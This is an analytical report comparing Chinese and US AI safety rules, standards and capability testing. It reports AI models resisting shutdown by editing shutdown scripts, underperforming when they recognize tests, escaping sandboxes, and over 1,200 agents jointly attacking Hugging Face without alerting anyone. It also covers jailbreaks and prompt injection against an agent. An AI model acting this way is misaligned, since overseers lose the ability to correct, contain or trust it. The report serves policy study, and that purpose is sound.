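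The thresholds apply to average scores, so a model can pass while failing completely on one subject. If 20 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse are about terrorism, the minimum for that risk, a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 but refused everything else would score 96 percent and pass. The test of risky answers would probably not catch the problem either. Its minimum is 50 terrorism questions out of 2,000, or about 25 in a sample of 1,000, and a model that failed only those would still score 97.5 percent. A human reviewer might well notice the pattern, but the thresholds would not require anyone to act on it.

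An average is a reasonable measure for a regulator who wants to reduce forbidden content on the internet, but it is a poor way to measure a danger where a single correct answer could be disastrous.

The 2025 standard keeps the main thresholds of TC260-003 but changes how some of them apply. A company that trains on text, images, audio and video must now check 4,000 items of each kind by hand, instead of 4,000 in total. The test questions must cover every language the service supports. TC260-003 required separate tests of the model's answers using keywords and classification models (programs that sort content into categories), but the 2025 standard combines them into one technical check.

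Some of the new requirements look hard to meet. For example, in a sample of 4,000 training items, every item with someone's personal information needs that person's consent or another legal basis. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated GB/T 45654-2025, has doubts about how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

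### What the 31 risks leave out

Both standards use the same list of 31 risks.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets |
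| Rights of other people | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy |
| Needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure |

None of the 31 items mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A determined examiner could fit some of these dangers under broader items. For example, instructions for growing a pathogen might count as endangering another person's health, and working malware might fall under the catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit. But the company writes the questions, and neither standard requires it to write any about these dangers.

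Loss of control does not fit even under the broad headings. The tests examine what a model writes in response to a question. An agent that breaks out of its testing environment, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, causes harm through its actions and could do so without writing a sentence that violates the list.

In 2024, TC260 included a paragraph in TC260-003 telling providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that someone would use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The paragraph came with no question bank, sample or pass rate. The 2025 standard omits it, so a company following only that standard finds less about catastrophic risk than it would have a year earlier. The drafters may have thought the subject belonged in the AI Safety Governance Framework, but that document has no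 role in this scoring.

The 2025 standard has more on computer security than its predecessor. Developers must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior), watch for malicious inputs, and separate the computers that train a model from those that run it. These measures protect the model and its users from attackers, but they would not show whether the model itself could hack into a bank.

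### Three cases at the edge of the rules

A public chatbot such as the Hangzhou company's is clearly subject to the filing and security assessment requirements. They would still apply if the company offered its model through a programming interface that other companies' software can call, because Article 22 of the interim measures counts that as providing a service. It is less clear whether selling access only to a few business customers amounts to serving "the public", because the measures do not define the term.

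Suppose the company then trains a much stronger model and keeps it for its own engineers, who use it to write code and design the next model. Article 2 exempts companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, with no limit based on capability or computing power. The company could therefore run the most capable model in China for years without filing it. Under this scheme, an internal model that could find flaws in power-grid software gets less scrutiny than a mediocre public chatbot. The exemption also covers the period before a public launch, when a developer knows least about what its new model can do.

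A third company develops its model in Shanghai but offers the service only to customers in Indonesia and Brazil. The interim measures do not cover this service either, because they apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 20 applies when a foreign service reaches users in the mainland and breaks Chinese rules. The CAC can then have other agencies use technical measures against the service, which in practice could mean blocking it. The filing and security assessment give foreign users of a Chinese model no comparable protection.

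Open-weight models complicate all three cases. The interim measures regulate services and do not mention publishing weights. A company that runs its own open-weight model as a chatbot in China would have to file the chatbot, but someone abroad who downloads the weights and builds a service for foreign users would not.

### Ethics review reaches the laboratory

The trial measures on AI ethics review apply to research and development, so they cover part of what the filing system leaves out. Legal 500 dates them to March 2026, while CSET says China released the final version in April. MIIT's August 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), sets out the procedure in detail, though the final text may differ.

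The draft covers AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human health, human dignity, the environment, public order or sustainable development. It does not exempt models that stay inside the company or that only foreigners will use.

Under the draft, universities, companies and other organizations set up an ethics committee if they have the means. Those without one can send a project to an outside service center. The project leader applies with a research plan, a description of the algorithms and data, and an assessment of how the technology could cause harm through its intended use, misuse or abuse. At least five members meet to consider an ordinary application, and the committee has 30 days to approve it, reject it or ask for changes. In most cases, the committee reviews an approved project again at least once a year, and it can suspend or end the project if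 the risks have changed.

One of the criteria is controllability, for which the committee considers whether users can direct a system and intervene in its basic operations, and whether developers can respond in an emergency. This comes much closer to addressing loss of control than any of the 31 risks. But unlike the filing tests, the draft has no set questions or pass mark, so one committee might run weeks of experiments to see whether a model resists correction, while another might accept a written assurance that it does not.

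The committee also belongs to the organization whose project it is judging. The draft calls for "effective measures" to keep it independent, but a member who wants to stop an expensive training run will still be opposing their own employer. For certain projects the draft therefore adds a second review by outside experts, who have 30 days to give their opinion, with follow-up reviews generally at least every six months. In the final measures, according to Legal 500, the activities that may need outside review include:

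- AI systems that can influence human behavior
- models with a significant impact on public opinion
- highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings

A model that runs a chemical plant without supervision seems to belong on that list. An agent that does AI research inside a company is a harder case. It might be highly autonomous and quite dangerous, but people don't normally consider a software laboratory safety-critical.

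Article 26 of the draft also weakens the outside review by letting a project skip the experts if it already goes through a process, such as the generative AI filing, that requires compliance with ethics requirements for approval. The aim is presumably to spare companies from answering the same questions twice. But the filing tests do not cover biological weapons or loss of control. If regulators accept the filing as a substitute, a powerful public model could avoid the one review in which outside experts might raise those subjects.

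The ethics measures are some evidence that Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously, because they are a binding rule on unreleased models, which censorship alone would not explain. The evidence would be stronger if the criteria were narrower, but they include public order and fairness as well as controllability, so a regulator with no particular fear of runaway AI could have written much the same text. CSET's note on the draft describes the draft's purpose as protecting both human lives and the "Communist Party-led social order".

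### Carr's argument

Madeline Carr, a scholar of global politics and cybersecurity, argued in October 2026 that China already has the kind of rules that American AI leaders are asking for. The comparison is awkward for the US government because American developers are free to decline to show it a model before release. The comparison holds fully only if China's rules bind companies, cover the systems that worry those leaders and address the dangers they have in mind.

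A Chinese developer cannot lawfully skip the filing, and the CAC's 2026 campaign against unfiled services suggests that officials mean to enforce the requirement. An American executive who wants the law to hold every competitor to the same standard could reasonably envy such a requirement.

The filing requirement covers a frontier model once it is offered to the public in mainland China, along with many weak models that raise little concern. It does not cover a frontier model that the company uses only internally or offers only to users abroad. Ethics review can cover both kinds of model, but mostly through the developer's own committee.

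The South Korean broadcaster SBS reports that Silicon Valley executives and experts have recently warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, amid cases of AI escaping control and being used in cyberattacks. A Chinese developer can pass every numerical test in GB/T 45654-2025 without learning whether its model poses any of these dangers.

Carr is right if she means China's legal framework. China has an agency with authority over AI services, a procedure that companies already know and a standard that officials can revise without a new statute. Adding 200 questions on biological weapons to the filing test would be easy compared with creating the test, though it would not extend the system to models that companies use only internally. Her claim is much weaker if she means that China already checks frontier models for the dangers behind the American warnings. The filing tests do not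 cover those dangers, and under the ethics measures they are examined only if a committee chooses to do so.

Chinese officials also seem to see a gap. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from combining AI with biology. Two months later, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) said it wanted more laws.

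### The legislation that China is preparing

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a senior official in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the commission was speeding up legislation to manage and supervise AI from development through use. The rules would cover areas from data to computing power. Wang also said developers and operators should strengthen their risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to SBS.

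*Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a fuller account on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, adds that the plan includes safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. To ease the burden on companies, the government would allow transition periods and set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies in a given industry can experiment and correct mistakes under looser rules. It would also review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones. The NDRC intends to keep encouraging open AI development through 2030, so the announcement does not suggest a retreat from open-weight models.

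If "whole life cycle" means what it appears to, the legislation could cover a model before its developer offers it to anyone, which would close the largest gap in the filing system. Its effect on companies depends heavily on its form, which news reports describe variously as legislation, guidelines or a set of standards. The NDRC can draft rules and press other agencies to act, but only the National People's Congress or its standing committee can pass a statute.

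Scholars have drafted proposals for a general AI law. Legal 500 describes a model law, drafted by a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, that would create a dedicated AI regulator, set separate duties for foundation models and require licenses for high-risk AI. A draft by scholars at China University of Political Science and Law would set duties according to risk, govern advanced systems more strictly and specify who is liable for harm. Licensing would give officials much more control than the present filing does, because they could refuse a license on the merits even when the paperwork was complete.

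Neither proposal has legal force. According to SBS and Báo Mới, the NDRC's announcement included no draft text and no date for publishing one. As of December 2026, the legislature had not published a draft.

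## Technical frameworks and standards in both countries

A technical framework lists the ways a technology can go wrong, pairs them with measures to prevent or limit the harm, and assigns those measures to developers, operators or users. China's main framework for AI is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version. The closest American equivalent is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and neither framework is law.

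Frameworks still matter because regulators and engineers need something more specific than a statute to work from. If a Chinese company gives a shopping agent an administrator's password and the agent deletes a customer database, an official investigating the incident can compare what the company did with what the framework recommends. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, says the latest version is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may follow. A framework has more influence once officials turn parts of it into enforceable standards.

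### Three versions in three years

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the committee wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and encourage governments, companies and researchers to coordinate. The risks it covered ranged from biased training data and deepfakes to systems that help someone learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons. The most extreme was an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, credited the first version with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

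Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the old structure, as SESEC notes, but sorted the risks more finely and added a way to grade them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found three other large changes: TC260 now discussed the dangers of open-weight models, warned of a steep fall in demand for traditional labor, and covered catastrophic risks in more depth. A new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first and called for people to keep the final decision. TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations".

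Wen says that version 2.0 of TC260's framework introduced the class of "derivative" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society, while Geopolitechs says that version 1.0 already included it. Version 1.0 did discuss job losses and AI's electricity use, so the two may disagree only about when TC260 made such risks a separate class.

The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week in Jinan. The largest additions concern agents and embodied AI, or AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary published on a South Korean news site, also mentions analyses of real incidents and new detail on regulatory sandboxes, including who may enter and when a participant is exempt from liability.

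Geopolitechs called version 1.0 of the framework a declaration and version 2.0 an instruction manual. A year later, OhmyNews compared version 2.0 to a map legend and called version 3.0 the practical manual. The framework has become more detailed each year, but observers seem to notice how vague each version was only after the next one is released.

### The three classes of risk in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three classes:

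- **Inherent risks** come from flaws in models, algorithms, data, or the chips and software that run them. A model that invents a drug dose is an example.
- **Application risks** arise when people use or misuse AI. This class covers agents, embodied AI and cyberattacks, among other subjects.
- **Derivative risks** are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 also puts a possible escape from human control here.

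The classes overlap, and loss of control appears in all of them. A model that deceives its testers is an inherent risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack on its own is an application risk, and AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk. A company looking for guidance on loss of control therefore has to look in several places.

The list also covers much more than accidents and crime. According to OhmyNews, it includes ideological security, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. TC260 classes foreign export controls as an inherent risk because, it says, "individual countries" use them to cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese official could easily call both a chip shortage and a hidden backdoor *anquan* problems, although only the backdoor is a flaw in a model. An American official who went through the list with a Chinese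 counterpart would soon find Washington's own policy among the risks.

Version 3.0 of the framework contains some of the most specific official Chinese writing on AI escaping human control. OhmyNews therefore oversimplifies when it concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. Its description of China's fear does fit much of the framework.

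### Loss of control, self-improvement and weapons

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can predict and control, and calls for vigilance. One of the framework's five principles, on preventing loss of control, echoes what Xi said about early warning and human control in his Shanghai speech.

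The section on models is more concrete. TC260 describes three kinds of behavior, which it draws from industry reports:

- Some models refused an order to shut down and kept working, for example by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognized that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a better evaluation.
- Some broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems because they wanted a higher test score.

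TC260 names no company, but the third item closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had already urged particular vigilance on 1 September about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

TC260 also accepts that these behaviors challenge the validity of safety evaluations. The admission is awkward because Chinese policy relies heavily on tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a high score is much weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

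The committee distinguishes cyberattacks by criminals who use AI from those that an AI agent decides by itself to carry out while pursuing a legitimate task.

TC260 had already addressed weapons in version 2.0, which warned that extremists might acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. One of its countermeasures was to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. This does not prevent retrieval, since a model can still find a document online and explain it even if the document was not in its training data.

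In the principles of version 3.0, the committee promises to study common rules for "catastrophic risks" and counts human survival among the things to protect, but does not mention weapons. According to OhmyNews, the new version includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, but neither OhmyNews nor Wen lists weapons among the main changes. Both focus on agents and robots.

### Grading an agent

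The grading principles in Appendix 1 are meant to match the strength of safeguards to the size of the risk. TC260 grades a system by how intelligent it is and by where and how widely people use it. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades, which are intended to lead to more detailed rules for each industry.

A developer might build an agent that restocks hospital pharmacies, starting with a modest version in one clinic and later selling a more capable one across the country.

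| Dimension | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Drafts orders for routine medicines, which a pharmacist checks and sends | Orders and pays for all medicines, including those for emergency wards |
| Level of intelligence | Reads stock records and follows a fixed rule | Plans purchases, chooses suppliers and changes its plan when deliveries fail |
| Scale | One clinic | 400 hospitals |

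The first version belongs near the bottom of the five grades because the pharmacist can correct the order if it includes too few bandages. A mistake by the later version could leave hundreds of hospitals without a medicine before anyone notices the cause, so that version belongs near the top. The exact grade would depend on the rules health regulators write.

A law firm's guide to governing agents, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, takes a similar approach with its own four-level scheme. An agent that drafts something for a person to submit is at the second level, and one that makes payments automatically is at the fourth. The firm advises stricter approval, testing and monitoring for the top two levels.

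Both schemes work reasonably well for business software but are harder to apply to an agent that does AI research inside a company. Such an agent also fits poorly into the ethics-review rules. It may be extremely capable, but only a dozen engineers might use it. If a grader averages the three dimensions, the agent gets a grade near the middle, but if the grader uses only the highest dimension, it gets one near the top. The second method would fit TC260's concern about self-improving AI much better.

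Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in version 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after releasing that version, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal grading standard. It still listed the grading of AI applications among its priorities in April 2026.

### The agent framework in Appendix 2

Appendix 2 covers an agent's full life cycle. According to OhmyNews, each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve high-risk operations. When an organization retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and stops any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff through hiring, delegation, sign-off and departure.

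This would mean giving the pharmacy agent its own account, so that investigators could tell its orders from the head pharmacist's. The hospital might let it buy from approved suppliers up to a spending limit but require approval for opioid orders. After replacing the agent, the hospital would need to check that no forgotten copy was still sending orders.

These controls would probably have prevented the visa applications that Anthropic's agent filed by mistake. The agent could not have reached the State Department's website if it had been given access only to the practice form. A rule that a person must approve anything sent to a government would also have stopped it.

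They offer much less protection against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents broke through the barriers meant to contain them. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports that more than 1,200 agents took part, coordinating on a makeshift message board. None alerted a researcher, and the developer noticed nothing until one of the targets began tracing the attack. Human approval works only if the agent cannot act without it. An instruction to ask will not stop an agent that is willing to break rules, so the limit has to be enforced by something the agent cannot change, such as a network that blocks the connection.

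### TC260's working group and the planned agent standards

China's work on agent standards sped up in early 2026 because of OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly among Chinese users. MIIT warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which AI Safety in China says got more than a million views on one social network. TC260 drafted a practice guide that covers OpenClaw from installation to removal.

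On 20 March TC260 announced WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. An earlier group had handled AI alongside other new technologies such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9. His deputies come from the emergency team, MIIT's research academy, a police research institute and a national center for evaluating information security. At the first meeting, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognize one another's evaluation results.

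TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, the grading of AI applications, and guardrails (software that blocks unsafe inputs or actions). WG9 is also supposed to propose a system of AI safety standards, which could update the plan that TC260 published in January 2025 to implement version 1.0. Concordia AI sees the new group as a sign that the committee is giving safety higher priority. That is probably right, though Concordia has since joined WG9 and is no longer an independent observer.

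TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China summarizes in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report identifies 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, and proposes eight standards. Six are priorities for the next one to two years, starting with a basic security framework. Others cover testing, connections between agents, and groups of agents that work together. Most of the threats are everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools. But the report also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia sees as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

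### The May 2026 opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint opinions on the use and development of agents. In Chinese government practice, "opinions" set a direction for officials and industry. Outlook India calls the document "rules" that place requirements on developers, while a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, classifies it as a policy document. The law firm's description is safer, and it means penalties would have to come from other laws or later standards.

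The three agencies name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They want developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by an agent. They also want users to know which decisions an agent makes on its own and to keep the final say.

The agencies also want agents to spread quickly. Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) describes the opinions as part of Beijing's plan for smart devices and agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027. Users will struggle to keep the final say over agents if they adopt them mainly to avoid making every decision themselves. For example, a pharmacist who has to approve 300 orders a day may soon approve them without reading them.

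By September 2026 China had begun drafting its strongest measure, a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Unlike the framework or the opinions, it would bind companies directly. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, said it would be the first such standard in the world. China has also issued a document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, but GB/Z denotes technical guidance, which is weaker than even a recommended GB/T standard.

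### NIST's framework and the American agent initiative

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organizations of any size or sector. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organization assigns responsibility for AI, works out where a system could cause harm, tests for those harms, and decides what to do about them. A hospital and a bank could both follow the framework and adopt very different safeguards.

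A 2024 companion document applies the framework to generative AI and lists help with chemical and biological weapons as one of 12 risks. The main framework covers control of AI systems only in general terms. National Law Review quotes its advice to define roles for human oversight and its mention of "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems". The framework presents a shutdown mechanism as useful but does not explain what to do about a model that disables one.

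In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards for agents that are secure and can work with one another. The initiative covers how an agent proves its identity, an engineering problem that China is also working on.

| | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | AI Agent Standards Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | From bad training data to loss of control, ideological security and foreign export controls | Harm to people, organizations and society from any AI system | Mainly the security and identity of agents |
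| Level of detail | Specific risks and countermeasures, with a separate appendix on agents | General goals that each organization adapts | A program for producing standards, not a set of controls |
| Who writes it | TC260 under CAC guidance, with 26 research institutes, universities and companies | NIST, after public consultation | CAISI, with industry leading on standards |
| Path to obligation | National standards, then rules for each industry | A law, regulator or contract has to adopt it | The same |

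How guidance becomes binding matters most to companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States. Their best example is the labeling of AI-generated content. TC260 included standards for it in its January 2025 plan, and they were in effect by that autumn. But labels also help the CAC control information, which was already one of its goals. The agent standard is a better test of whether China moves as fast on other dangers. Drafting began within months of the first OpenClaw warnings, which supports their prediction so far.

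NIST cannot give its framework legal force itself, so that force has to come from others, such as state legislatures. Texas, for example, passed an AI law in 2025 that does not require companies to follow NIST's guidance on generative AI, but offers a defense to those that substantially comply with it and find their own violations through an internal review.

National Law Review says most governance frameworks assume that a person can observe an AI system, evaluate it and intervene, and doubts that this will remain true as AI does more of the work of building AI. The problem applies to both countries. TC260 describes it more fully than NIST does, but its agent framework still depends heavily on human approval. National Law Review recommends continuous monitoring and outside review in addition to one-time testing.

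### Are the Chinese countermeasures still thin?

Sheehan and Singer's main criticism of version 2.0 was about its treatment of open-weight models. TC260 had warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models" and that flaws in one model could spread to everything built on it. But its only countermeasure was to call on developers and others to do more to assess how such flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer called this "unsatisfying", though they thought it significant that TC260 had acknowledged the problem.

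In Version 3.0, TC260 diagnoses the problem better, now stating that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because the developer alone designs their safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. This criticism is fair, but it also suits China's interests because the country's leading developers favor open weights.

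The remedies seem to have improved less. Wen says version 3.0 calls for stronger safety management in the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain, which sounds much like the previous year's advice. Neither he nor OhmyNews describes a measure that would still work after someone had downloaded a model's weights. By contrast, a company can turn the advice on agents' identities, permissions and retirement into a checklist. On this evidence, version 3.0 addresses the criticism that the framework was thin for agents, but not for open models.

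Open models are hard to safeguard partly for technical reasons. Developers cannot use one-click control on a model that runs on someone else's computer, so most safeguards have to be applied before publication. Keeping weapons data out of training is one of the few measures in version 2.0 that would still work after a model is downloaded, although a skilled user might train the missing knowledge back in.

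China also has trouble carrying out the assessments it already recommends. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical center under the CAC, said the country urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. His comments appeared in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio.

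Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, have made a more substantial proposal for a permanent center that would assess the risks of open models and sort them into three tiers by capability and how far they could spread. They do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they say this could change quickly if capabilities jump. The top tier would contain highly capable models that could pose serious threats if misused. If TC260 told developers what they must do before publishing a model in that tier, it would directly answer Sheehan and Singer's objection.

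## Who tests models for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In the United States, CAISI runs such tests on models that developers submit voluntarily. In China, a state research academy and a few laboratories do similar testing, but a company can complete the CAC's filing without it.

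### Capability and forbidden content

The filing tests count how often a chatbot gives forbidden answers and how often it refuses a question. A capability evaluator measures what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. For example, a model that refuses a request to break into a company's network passes a content test. To test hacking ability, an evaluator turns off the safeguards where possible, gives the model tools and a practice network, and records how far it gets.

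The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that evaluators distinguish a model's harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A developer might reasonably offer the public a model that is good at hacking through a closed service with strong safeguards, but publishing the model's weights would be much riskier because users could remove those safeguards.

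The problem with using averages in the filing tests matters even more here, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of taking over a practice network on each independent attempt, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

A tester needs access before release, while the developer can still hold the model back. The developer also has to supply a version with reduced safeguards, or the tester will mostly measure refusals. Testing requires experienced hackers to build a realistic practice network and biologists to judge instructions for growing a pathogen. The tester should be independent of the developer and of officials who want a particular result. A bad result needs some consequence, such as a delay, a required repair or publication under the developer's name.

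### CAICT's tests in 2025 and 2026

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under MIIT, launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. The first version included tests of a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to the ChinAI newsletter's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Jeff Ding, the political scientist who writes the newsletter, noticed that CAICT's update for early 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and concluded that the benchmark was shrinking.

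Ding withdrew that conclusion in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), after finding a more serious set of tests that he had missed. In July 2025 CAICT had released evaluations of 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

CAICT published the full results that November, and AI Safety in China summarized them:

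- When testers described a program in words, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs needed no changes to cause real harm. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks, in which the user words a request to get around the safeguards.
- When testers supplied code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7 percent of the time.
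- When testers asked for an explanation of existing code, the models made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse.

This was a real dangerous-capability evaluation because CAICT checked whether an untrained person could get a working weapon. However, all 15 models were already open-source, so a high-risk rating could not keep any of them out of circulation. CAICT also left most of the results anonymous, so a bank choosing a coding model could learn that two of the 15 were high-risk but not which two.

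CAICT has spent less effort on other catastrophic risks. In the same November 2025 report, it ranked governance priorities by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It rated loss of control a medium-low priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China called it surprising that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

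For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. ChinAI lists five categories, with examples of the tests in each:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal safety of AI | Safety of coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
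| AI used for security | Automated tests of agents |
| AI infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

In the last example, "autonomy" might mean how much programming an AI does unaided, and measuring that would help track self-improvement. But it could also mean independence from foreign suppliers, as it did in Xi's Politburo speech.

When a developer registers a model, CAICT gets the cooperation it would need to test that model before release. However, a company with a worrying model can choose not to register. The scheme rewards companies that do well with a certificate but puts no comparable pressure on those that never apply.

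### The benchmark of July 2026

Another institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a new safety benchmark. It said that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standardized testing platform to support compliance. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The institute plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures.

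The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, as does GB/T 45654-2025, the standard behind the filing tests, so the institute probably took its list from there. In that case, the new benchmark would test the same risks more rigorously but leave the same gaps in coverage of catastrophic risks. Better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) would still help, because an attacker who wants malware has to get past the same safeguards as someone who wants a banned political essay.

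### CnAISDA

CnAISDA brings several Chinese testers together under one name. Its founders launched it in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its members include:

- CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Tsinghua University, which supplies the association's address and telephone number
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research center
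- the China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT body with little previous connection to AI safety

The association's prominent experts include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They have the standing to speak to foreign governments and to get the Chinese government's attention.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, described the association's main function as representing China abroad rather than testing models. Its leaders credibly claimed to have government support, but the exact relationship was unclear. The network structure also let Beijing avoid choosing one institution as its national tester. This is politically convenient but leaves nobody clearly responsible for examining a dangerous model.

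The body's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first and calls it a research network. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed it mainly to have a voice in international discussions, though they believe the experts' concern about catastrophe is genuine.

### Chinese tests outside the regulator

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has no regulatory power, worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build PACEbench, a test of hacking ability. The researchers thought existing tests were too easy and artificial, so they used networks of several computers, gave the model incomplete information about its target, and included real defenses. Some attacks required the model to exploit one flaw to reach the next.

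The researchers tested seven frontier models. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that the models solved some simple tasks but did much worse on larger networks, and that none got past defenses such as web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world hacking. That conclusion soon became outdated, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face the following summer, but the test design may remain useful for longer.

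Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four risk areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia runs published benchmarks and gives each model a capability score and a safety score. Models that score high on capability and low on safety cause the most concern. The platform also tracks a risk index in each area, so readers can see whether safeguards are keeping up with capabilities.

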